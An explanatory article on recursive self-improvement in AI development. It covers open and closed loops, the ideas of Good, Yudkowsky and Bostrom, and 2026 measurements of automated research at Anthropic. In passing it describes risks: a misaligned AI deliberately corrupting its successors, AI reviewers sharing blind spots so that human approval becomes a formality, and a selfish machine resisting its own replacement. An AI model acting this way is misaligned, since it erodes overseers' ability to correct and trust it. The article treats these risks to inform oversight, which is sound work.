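# Closed-Loop Recursive Self-Improvement as an AI Safety Risk

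## The idea of AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve or build AI systems, so that each gain helps produce the next. For instance, a model that writes better training software contributes to a better model, which can then write even better training software. Mathematicians were outlining versions of the idea by the 1950s. By 2026, the companies building the most capable models were saying that recursive self-improvement could soon be possible with their own products.

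In a closed loop, the process runs from idea to finished successor without needing human work or decisions at any step. Writers on AI safety treat this form as a risk of its own. They worry about both misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems. Today's models already show misalignment on rare occasions, and people have a chance to notice it while they do part of the work on each new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about the company's progress towards automating its own research, raises the possibility that such faults would compound as models build their successors, until people lose control.

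### From research idea to working model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Anthropic divides the work of building one into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). The two alternate for months.

Improving an AI model begins with choosing a direction. Somebody decides, for example, that the next model should handle longer tasks or cost less to run, and picks a few promising changes out of hundreds. This takes research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. An AI that did this step would choose the research goals itself, and would also have to recognise when a line of work was unlikely to succeed. Anthropic wrote in June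 2026 that large gaps remained between Claude and people in this kind of judgement.

A research direction is too vague to test, so researchers design experiments. In a typical one, they train two small models that differ in a single respect, such as the mix of text they learn from, and compare how well each predicts text it has never seen. They have to choose the size of the models, the measure, and how big a difference would convince them. Automating this step would mean giving an AI a goal and getting back a plan. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial in which a group of Claude systems studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in safety research. The systems designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

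Coding is the part of AI development where automation has gone furthest. Training software has to spread one calculation over thousands of chips, and small mistakes in it can ruin weeks of work. Engineers began by copying snippets from chatbots and now direct AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and reacting to what happens. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, but people still reviewed much of it, and their reviews became the bottleneck.

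Running experiments involves starting jobs, watching for crashes, repairing what breaks and collecting results. An agent can do this overnight. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. But agents still need compute, the computing power used to train models, run experiments and operate AI systems. However many good ideas a laboratory has, it can only run as many experiments as its chips allow. Much of what it hopes to find is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model with the same compute or an equally capable one with less. An AI that found such methods would let its developer do more with the chips it already owned.

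After the small experiments, the developer commits to a recipe and starts the large training run. For weeks or months, the software adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training material well. Further training then turns it into a useful assistant or agent. To do this step, an AI would have to launch the run, monitor it, decide when to restart it, and have the authority to spend the money. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a toy version, in which the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so from a single prompt, and when asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that built it, which is unsurprising given how little compute an ordinary user gets.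 The experiment shows that an AI can carry out the steps in sequence, but not that it can find the improvements needed to produce something better than itself.

The next step is evaluation. Staff measure what the new model can do, look for dangerous abilities and check whether it behaves as intended, and then someone decides whether it passes. AI already does some of this work: Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. An AI in charge of the whole step would choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether its own successor passes. The two models may share blind spots, so the evaluator could miss flaws in its successor.

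Finally, the company deploys the model internally, often before the public can use it, and its own researchers use it in their work. This makes development a loop, because the new model helps build the next one. Automating this step would mean that an AI decided which code, chips and passwords its successor could use.

### Open and closed loops

A thermostat is the standard example of a closed loop. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature somebody has set, and switches the heating on or off. The heating changes the room, the thermostat measures again, and nobody needs to stand by. Now remove the thermostat and let a person read a thermometer and work the switch. The same information goes round, but it passes through the person, and when the person goes out the regulation stops. An open loop in AI development is like the second arrangement. (Control engineers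 use "open loop" more narrowly, for a device that takes no account of its results at all, such as a heater on a timer.)

By this standard, AI development at Anthropic was an open loop in mid-2026. Each Claude model helped to make the next, but people picked the problems, reviewed code and judged results. A loop stays open as long as any step needs a person, even if more of the other steps are automated. If AI did everything except choose the direction, development might go many times faster, but it would still stop eventually if the staff stopped working. A reasonable practical test of whether the loop is closed is whether development would continue without them.

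A thermostat pushes the temperature back towards a fixed point and never becomes a better thermostat, whereas in recursive self-improvement each improvement helps produce the next, and the system making the improvements changes. Closure and recursion are therefore separate properties. A program that retrained a model every night by an unchanging recipe would be a closed loop, but it wouldn't get any better at making models. A laboratory full of people can already have a recursive process without being a closed loop, if its AI tools help to build better AI tools.

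It is not always clear whether a self-improvement loop is closed. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event organised by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The members soon found that they had to agree on what the term meant. It could include AI speeding up a process in which people still do some steps, which Conitzer thought was already happening. It could also mean that AI does all the work and people only supply hardware or approve each proposal. If the process cannot continue without that approval, the loop is still formally open, but approval can become a formality, and the loop may then be closed in practice. Conitzer compares the reviewer to a judge who must decide on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges rarely overrule a simple system in a familiar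 setting, a reviewer will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that recommends its even more capable successor.

### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea in lectures in 1949. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his suggestion that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while any machine above it could build one more complex than itself. The statistician I. J. Good added the missing element, intelligence, in a 1959 paper. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then scaling it up to that of a human baby and a little further. Its builders would then educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would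 happen in 1978. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

The famous version of this idea is I. J. Good's, from 1965. Chalmers's philosophical analysis, *The Singularity* (2010), quotes Good's passage and reconstructs the argument in steps. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it is no better than the best machine people can design, so it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to each one after it. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

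Good's inference depends on assumptions that he did not defend. Chalmers points out that it treats intelligence as something that can be measured and compared across very different systems, and that it moves from what machines could do to what they will do. Chalmers calls whatever prevents a system from exercising a capacity it has a "defeater", which may be a disaster, a lack of inclination, or deliberate intervention. The inference also overlooks that every machine in an endless series can be better than the last without the series getting very far, if the gains shrink quickly enough (a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on never add up to more than one). Of the steps described above, Good's argument applies most directly to the research. Making the machine is a separate task, and the large training run needs chips and electricity however clever the designer is.

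Good was hopeful about ultraintelligent machines, within limits. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. But his sentence about the last invention also requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that quotations often omit but Gizmodo includes.

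Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, turned the argument into a design programme. In *Re*, a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1999) claims to have coined the term "seed AI" and defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could create new infrastructure for itself.

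A longer treatment, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays the same while the material it works on grows. In human culture, for example, accumulated knowledge makes more knowledge easier to get, but the brains doing the work stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, the improvements make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky did not expect a stupid program to start this process by itself. Programmers would dominate the early stages while the AI took over small parts of the work. Only much later might the AI reach a point where "progress can continue in the absence of human programmers", which is very nearly the closed loop.

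A seed AI edits itself, but today's models mostly do not work that way. A language model's abilities depend largely on the numbers produced by training, and nobody knows how to make the model generally smarter by rewriting those numbers one at a time. In the modern version of the idea, AI therefore develops a successor model instead, and each round requires a new training run.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the subject to a wide readership with the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critical paper, sets out its central formula:

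dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the intelligence of the system and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. O is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. The effort can be written as O = αI + β, where αI is the AI's own contribution and β is the contribution from outside, such as from a team of researchers. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, because every increase in I adds to the effort that produces the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the speed of the process, describes a "crossover" after which much of the optimization power comes from the AI. In the formula, this happens around the point where αI overtakes β. The crossover need not coincide with the closing of the loop, because an AI could supply nine tenths of the effort while people still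 controlled a step that nothing could bypass.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall. Benthall objects that it might well rise, since a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off at a constant, and intelligence grows steadily instead of exploding. Benthall does not call this argument decisive, and it isn't, because neither side had units for intelligence or a measurement of recalcitrance. The algebra only shows that the dispute depends on recalcitrance.

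### What changed by 2026

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, listed self-improvement among their topics. Half a century later, Hall (2007) reported in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build a system that improved itself indefinitely had consistently failed. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

Conitzer writes that recursive self-improvement became plausible once models could program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work on a task for hours. Conitzer also lists new companies built around it, including Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. The large developers began to discuss it too. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that the process could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help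 build its own successors* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer, quotes a later statement in which OpenAI sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

These companies have products to sell and shares to float, so some scepticism is in order. Conitzer agrees, but doubts that any firm would advertise by explaining how much damage its product could do. A better reason for caution is that the announcements mix observations with forecasts. The companies report that AI now does much of the engineering, and other people can ask for the records behind that claim. They also predict that AI will soon choose the research directions, though Anthropic itself wrote that it was "not there yet"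 and that the outcome was not inevitable.

The companies and the reporters who cover them also do not all mean the same thing by the phrase. Anthropic's essay reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor "fully autonomously". Scientific American's report on the essay described systems that do so "with little human input", which would leave the loop open.

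## Telling which process a claim describes

A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun can refer to at least four processes. AI may be speeding up human researchers, who still run every stage of the work. AI may be doing most of the work while people choose the directions and judge the results. AI may be building its successor unaided, which is the closed loop. Or a single system may be rewriting itself, like Yudkowsky's seed AI.

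Assistance, delegation and unaided building differ in how much of the work humans do, from a great deal to none. Self-rewriting is independent of that amount. A small program can edit its own code while its owner approves every change, and a company could hand all of its model development to AI agents that never edit their own code.

Evidence for one process is often poor evidence for another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, distinguishes the claim that AI can assist research from the claim that better AI strengthens this assistance. A third claim is that the research can become autonomous enough to keep the improvement going. Showing that AI assists research does not establish either of the other two claims.

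### Definitions in safety writing

Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement requires AI to develop its successor "fully autonomously", and only one of the three futures the company describes meets it. In another, which Anthropic thought in mid-2026 was the likely course, AI development becomes "substantially automated" while people still set directions and judge results. Under this definition, a laboratory could hand nearly all its research work to AI before recursive self-improvement had occurred.

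At the other extreme, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical paper on how fast such a process could run, deliberately uses the term "very inclusively". It applies the term whether people do almost all the work or none, whether the AI edits its own files or builds a new system, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. This breadth helps when comparing every kind of growth the feedback could produce, but it also means that the process has arguably been under way since 2016. One of Ord's examples is from that year, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks.

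Conitzer writes of "an AI system designing and creating another, better AI system", which then does the same. This leaves open how much people may help, which the FAR.AI working group had to sort out, among other questions. Conitzer thinks a deeper problem was that the members had different outcomes in mind. They might have been imagining a much stronger version of today's AI, still mostly confined to computers, or an AI that runs factories and builds robots, or one whose thinking people could not follow at all. People who imagine different outcomes can disagree about safety conditions even if they agree on a definition.

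Sienicki and Sienicki use "autonomous recursive self-improvement" to mean that AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements, "with limited human direction". A laboratory whose staff still set broad goals might qualify, although it would fail Anthropic's test. No single AI has to rewrite itself, since agents, people, automated tests and computers can form the loop together. They also ask anyone who uses the term to specify how much people do, and where. Few of the other definitions include this request, though following it would settle many arguments.

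The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a programme to work out oversight rules, concerns "systems that can modify their own behavior". This wording best fits self-rewriting. Taken literally, it includes an assistant that saves notes on a user's preferences, and it could exclude an AI that builds a separate successor without changing itself. Krystal Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

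The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute, published in November 2026, has a more practical scheme that gives the milder process its own name. It uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI, and "recursive self-improvement" for full automation with no human intervention.

Journalists and bloggers often borrow it. In an Axios explainer, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as building better versions "without human guidance", then reports as a sign that it is close that OpenAI's systems run experiments "as directed by humans". In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) argues that "a crude form" is already happening, partly because AI agents help to produce the practice tasks that laboratories use to train new models. That claim is correct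 by Ord's definition but wrong by Anthropic's.

### Self-improvement as a family of methods

Machine-learning researchers often mean something more modest. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) survey methods by which a model improves "without continuous human-in-the-loop supervision". They require the process to be autonomous, running without people labelling data or correcting mistakes as it goes, and continuous, with each round building on earlier ones. They allow outside help, such as a stronger teacher model or a program that checks answers. The paper calls the process a "closed-loop lifecycle", in which the model gathers data, selects the best of it, trains on it and refines its answers, with automated evaluation throughout.

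Many of the individual methods are ordinary. In one, a Llama model rated web pages for educational value, and researchers used the ratings to train a filter that kept only the more educational pages. Models trained on those pages scored better on standard tests than models trained on the unfiltered collection. People designed the method and decided what to do with the result, but it counts as a contribution to self-improvement because a model did a job that people or hand-written rules used to do.

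Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves and who checks the improvement. Nearly all the papers describe what Chen, Wang and Qu call bounded self-refinement, in which a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests, determines what counts as better and people audit the results. Closed loops, in which a system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review, were rare. The rarest were closed loops in which the system also changes its own standard of success, and Chen, Wang and Qu think these have the highest safety stakes. They sorted this sample of papers largely by keyword, and it excludes work that the big laboratories have not published.

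The term "recursive self-improvement" is now also used for agents whose underlying model never changes. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, applies the term to systems that revise their prompts, tools and memory around a frozen model. The paper places its own method on the lower three levels of a five-level scale from Duan and colleagues. At the top level, a system improves the improvement process itself.

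People using these two vocabularies disagreed over a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2026. It was the first formal workshop devoted to recursive self-improvement, and the organisers expected more than 500 people. Their proposal and website said little about safety. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called the research itself "unconscionable" and complained that people were treating it like an arcane mathematics problem. Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, conceded that the organisers could make the safety emphasis clearer. But Zhuge thought the field was at an early stage, wanted to encourage many methods of improving skills, and said that safety research would be very welcome.

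This disagreement is partly about words. Krueger was objecting to the pursuit of something that safety writers had long associated with an intelligence explosion, while Zhuge was describing a collection of techniques. But this difference doesn't fully answer Krueger's objection, because somebody could use better techniques for bounded self-refinement to build a larger loop, and the organisers had chosen the name used for that larger loop.

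### Three meanings of "closed"

In control theory, any system that feeds its results back in as input, such as a thermostat, is a closed loop. Some safety writers have proposed restricting AI that is closed-loop in roughly this sense. They argue that an open-loop system cannot use its results to improve itself, so a person has to make the improvements and gets a chance to exercise judgement.

People who know industrial control objected that the rule would cover far too many systems. Self-driving cars and drones are closed loops, and so are the controllers that factories have used since the mid-1990s, some of which are neural networks. Engineers already limit how far and how fast such a controller may change anything, and the critics thought regulators should start from that experience. They also doubted that a chatbot is a closed loop merely because it rereads its own output, since their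 definition requires that the system also receive an evaluation of that output against some goal.

The objection is a sound argument against a general ban. It does not apply to the narrower worry about a development process that no longer needs people, because a factory controller adjusts valves and does not design the next controller. But it does show that a company can truthfully say it runs closed-loop AI when it is doing nothing unusual.

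*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses another definition, under which a loop is closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of what is correct. A system that writes mathematical proofs and learns from a formal proof checker may need no people, but its loop is open in this sense because the checker is independent. A model that grades its own essays and trains on the grades is in a closed loop, even if a person starts each training run.

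### Four questions for sorting a claim

The first question is what the process improves. It could be a single answer, a prompt, a set of tools, a model's weights, the next model, or the procedure for making improvements. In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reasonably answers that the word is purely structural, meaning that the process acts on itself, whichever systems take part. On that reading, whoever makes the claim has to say where the process begins and ends, since it could cover one agent, one company or the whole industry. Salvaggio also points out that progress on tasks a computer can mark, such as coding, need not extend to the other abilities that self-improvement would require.

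The next question is whether the gain feeds back into the improver. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's original sense expands a system's "capacity to improve", and higher task scores alone do not count. A direct way to check is what Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call a swap test, which gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what they produce. Without the swap, the later improver may look better only because it started with a better system.

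Researchers seldom run this test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies whose authors described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points at a matched budget. Only 22% of the 90 checked the results of two or more complete reruns, so many of the reported gains could come from one lucky run. A paper's description of its system as recursive self-improvement is therefore little evidence of recursion, though the reported gains may still be real.

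*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that Duan and colleagues make a similar distinction at the top level of their scale. A system reaches that level "structurally" if later versions inherit and reuse changes to the improvement mechanism. Those changes may not improve the mechanism, so the system reaches the level "effectively" only if its successors are demonstrably better, on comparable budgets and under independent assessment.

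A list of the steps that still need people is more useful than a percentage, because a single such step keeps the loop open. It also matters whether people are needed only once, to set a goal and build the test, or in every cycle. Yang and colleagues count a process as autonomous if it runs by itself "once deployed", however much human effort went into the set-up. That is fair for a training method, but a laboratory that needed the same effort for each successor model would not have closed its loop.

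The last question is whether human approval is informed or has become the formality that Conitzer fears. The two look alike from outside, so an assessor could ask how often reviewers refuse, how long they have to decide, and whether they see any evidence apart from the AI's own account. If reviewers have never refused anything and see only a summary that the AI wrote, their approval isn't much of a safeguard.

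### Four cases

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores results. Language models then propose changes, the evaluator ranks the new programs, and the best go back into a pool for further changes. AlphaEvolve does not redesign itself in this process, but some of the programs it has improved are part of the infrastructure for developing AI, so it can benefit indirectly when those improvements make work on later models faster or cheaper.

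The system needs people for more than the first instruction. The mathematical experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out how to express their goals so that the system would find valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between a standard design and the best possible performance. The researchers built the environment, ran the system at small scale, looked at results it had not been optimising, worked out why those lagged, and ran it again at larger scale. The people approving the work were well informed, and this was plainly a case of AI speeding up human researchers.

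Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch script is harder to classify. Ord cites Karpathy's work as a minor example of partial automation, in which AI runs experiments to improve AI systems iteratively. Iterative improvement may or may not improve the agent that runs the experiments. If that agent stays the same while the system it works on gets better, the script is still a fixed improver, however long it runs. It would become recursive if the improved system took over the experiments.

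The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to a system rewriting itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test, because such proofs are impossible in practice. The experiment started with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools, and ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the program chose an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The program added the new version to the archive if it worked and could still edit code. Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another coding test.

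Whether the gain fed back into self-modification depends on an assumption that Zhang and colleagues state openly, that an agent that does better on coding tests is also better at modifying itself. They argue that self-modification is just another coding task, which is plausible. A version in which the original agent made all the changes did worse. This is evidence for recursion, but it falls short of a swap test because by the later rounds the two versions were working on different material. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen, as did the rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive, so the successor was a better set of tools and workflows around the same model. Later systems have gone further. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making modifications can also be edited in Hyperagents.

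A company whose AI writes most of its code is a more consequential case. At Anthropic, the obvious example, Claude wrote over 80% of newly merged code in May 2026. This work improves the next model, which then helps build the one after, so improvements feed back into development. It was still delegation, because people chose the goals. The 80% figure is not evidence either way about whether the people approving the code understood it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is useful, but an engineer who relies on it to approve Claude's code is partly trusting the system under review.

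### A separate category of risk

Recursive self-improvement concerns how AI models are developed, while most categories of AI risk concern what a model can do, such as help somebody build a weapon. A test of one finished model can therefore miss recursive self-improvement. Some developers' formal safety policies already treat automated AI research as a separate category.

Ord gives several reasons why the process might be dangerous regardless of how capable its first models are. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to respond. A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. Larger jumps between releases would leave no chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful systems. And a developer a few months ahead could turn its lead into a decisive one.

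Sienicki and Sienicki are more guarded, calling recursive improvement a possible "risk amplifier" that is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe and could also improve defences and safety tests. They would compare the time between important new capabilities reaching deployment with the time it takes to assess them and respond. If capabilities arrive faster than people can assess and respond to them, safeguards may fall behind, although existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and a developer can delay release. The category is therefore useful even to someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible, because gradual progress can also move faster than people can check it.

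Ord's dangers begin at different points. Capabilities can pull ahead of safety work while people still choose every research direction, so a rule that applies only at full autonomy would come too late for that problem. Corruption of successors depends more on how much of the development work AI does and how well people can inspect that work. The AI Security Institute writes that the greater the AI's share of the work, "the more each generation shapes the next".

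A vague definition therefore misdirects safeguards. A rule against AI that modifies itself would apply to a robot revising its list of skills, but might exempt a laboratory whose agents build an entirely new model. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Until there are, a developer can truthfully tell investors that it has recursive self-improvement under Ord's definition and tell regulators that it does not under Anthropic's.

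## Measuring how much AI research is automated and how much faster it goes

A company that announces it has automated much of its research could mean any of three measurements. Automation share is the fraction of AI R&D work that AI does under a stated degree of human supervision. Ability is how well a model performs on assigned research tasks. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period.

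The share of AI research that is automated, AI performance on research tests, and the pace of progress can change independently. An AI might write 90% of a laboratory's code without speeding up progress, because a shortage of chips holds up the experiments. A model might outperform every researcher on a test that is nothing like the laboratory's real work. The pace of progress might also double because the company bought many more chips, with no help from AI.

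### How much of the work AI does

The measure Anthropic publicises most is Claude's share of merged code, which rose from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. Merged code is easy to count, but the count leaves out deciding what to build and interpreting experimental results. It also doesn't distinguish between code that an engineer specified in detail and code that Claude wrote unsupervised.

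Anthropic also put the share of its R&D work that AI did under only light supervision at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. This is compatible with AI writing 80% of the code, since people can direct and check code they don't write. The supervision figure is the better guide to whether the loop is closing, because it measures how much of the work AI does without close human oversight. But people still supervised that 26% lightly, and the other 74% needed more human involvement.

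Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data, including the rise from 1% to 26% in five months. Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work already automated, but a company presumably automates the easiest work first.

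OpenAI's main disclosure of November 2026 was a record of how well its models predict text. This record can show how fast the models are improving, but not how much of the research AI did.

### Ability on research tasks

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The human figure is the time needed to reach a fixed speedup, and a researcher given a week would presumably get further, so the ratio of 52 to 4 doesn't measure how much better Claude is than a person. The test also supplies the goal and the measure of success, and finding those is a large part of real research.

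Anthropic's April 2026 trial, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, allows a more direct comparison with people. It measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two people work perhaps 80 hours in a week, so the agents had about ten times as long. The margin is still large, and software agents can easily supply the extra hours.

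Anthropic measured research taste using real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems with Claude, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

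These moments were chosen because the human had erred. On 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the model's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. Whether a laboratory would gain by letting the model decide also depends on how often researchers err. If they erred in one decision in ten, the model would have the better idea in about 24% of all decisions (a tenth of 64% plus nine tenths of 20%). The model could still be very useful as an adviser whose suggestions people could ignore. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either level because the moments stayed the same while the models changed, although a Claude model graded other Claude models throughout.

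METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

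The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was unsurprised. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark, which don't include choosing a research direction. Designing good evaluations is a routine part of building a frontier model, so this failure is more direct evidence about what AI R&D still needs people for than a long time horizon is.

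METR needed new tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones to measure. A benchmark saturates when models score close to 100%, after which their scores no longer show which model is better. SWE-bench went from low single digits to saturation in two years. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. Time horizons have the same weakness, though less obviously, because METR can only locate a model's limit if some tasks are too hard for it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the old set, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". A chart that shows only the central estimates can make the trend look like a clean exponential.

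### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for the acceleration factor is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

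The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concludes more loosely that Anthropic is probably improving its models around twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

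The looseness is justified because the estimate depends a lot on the method of analysis. METR's alternative choices give estimates from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, part of the 1.9 comes from a faulty baseline.

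In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) found that the data in the graph also fit a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, and dprkay accepts that argument. How much of the gain came from the jump matters for predicting later progress, because a company gets a jump only once from moving to a larger class of model, while a steeper slope keeps producing gains.

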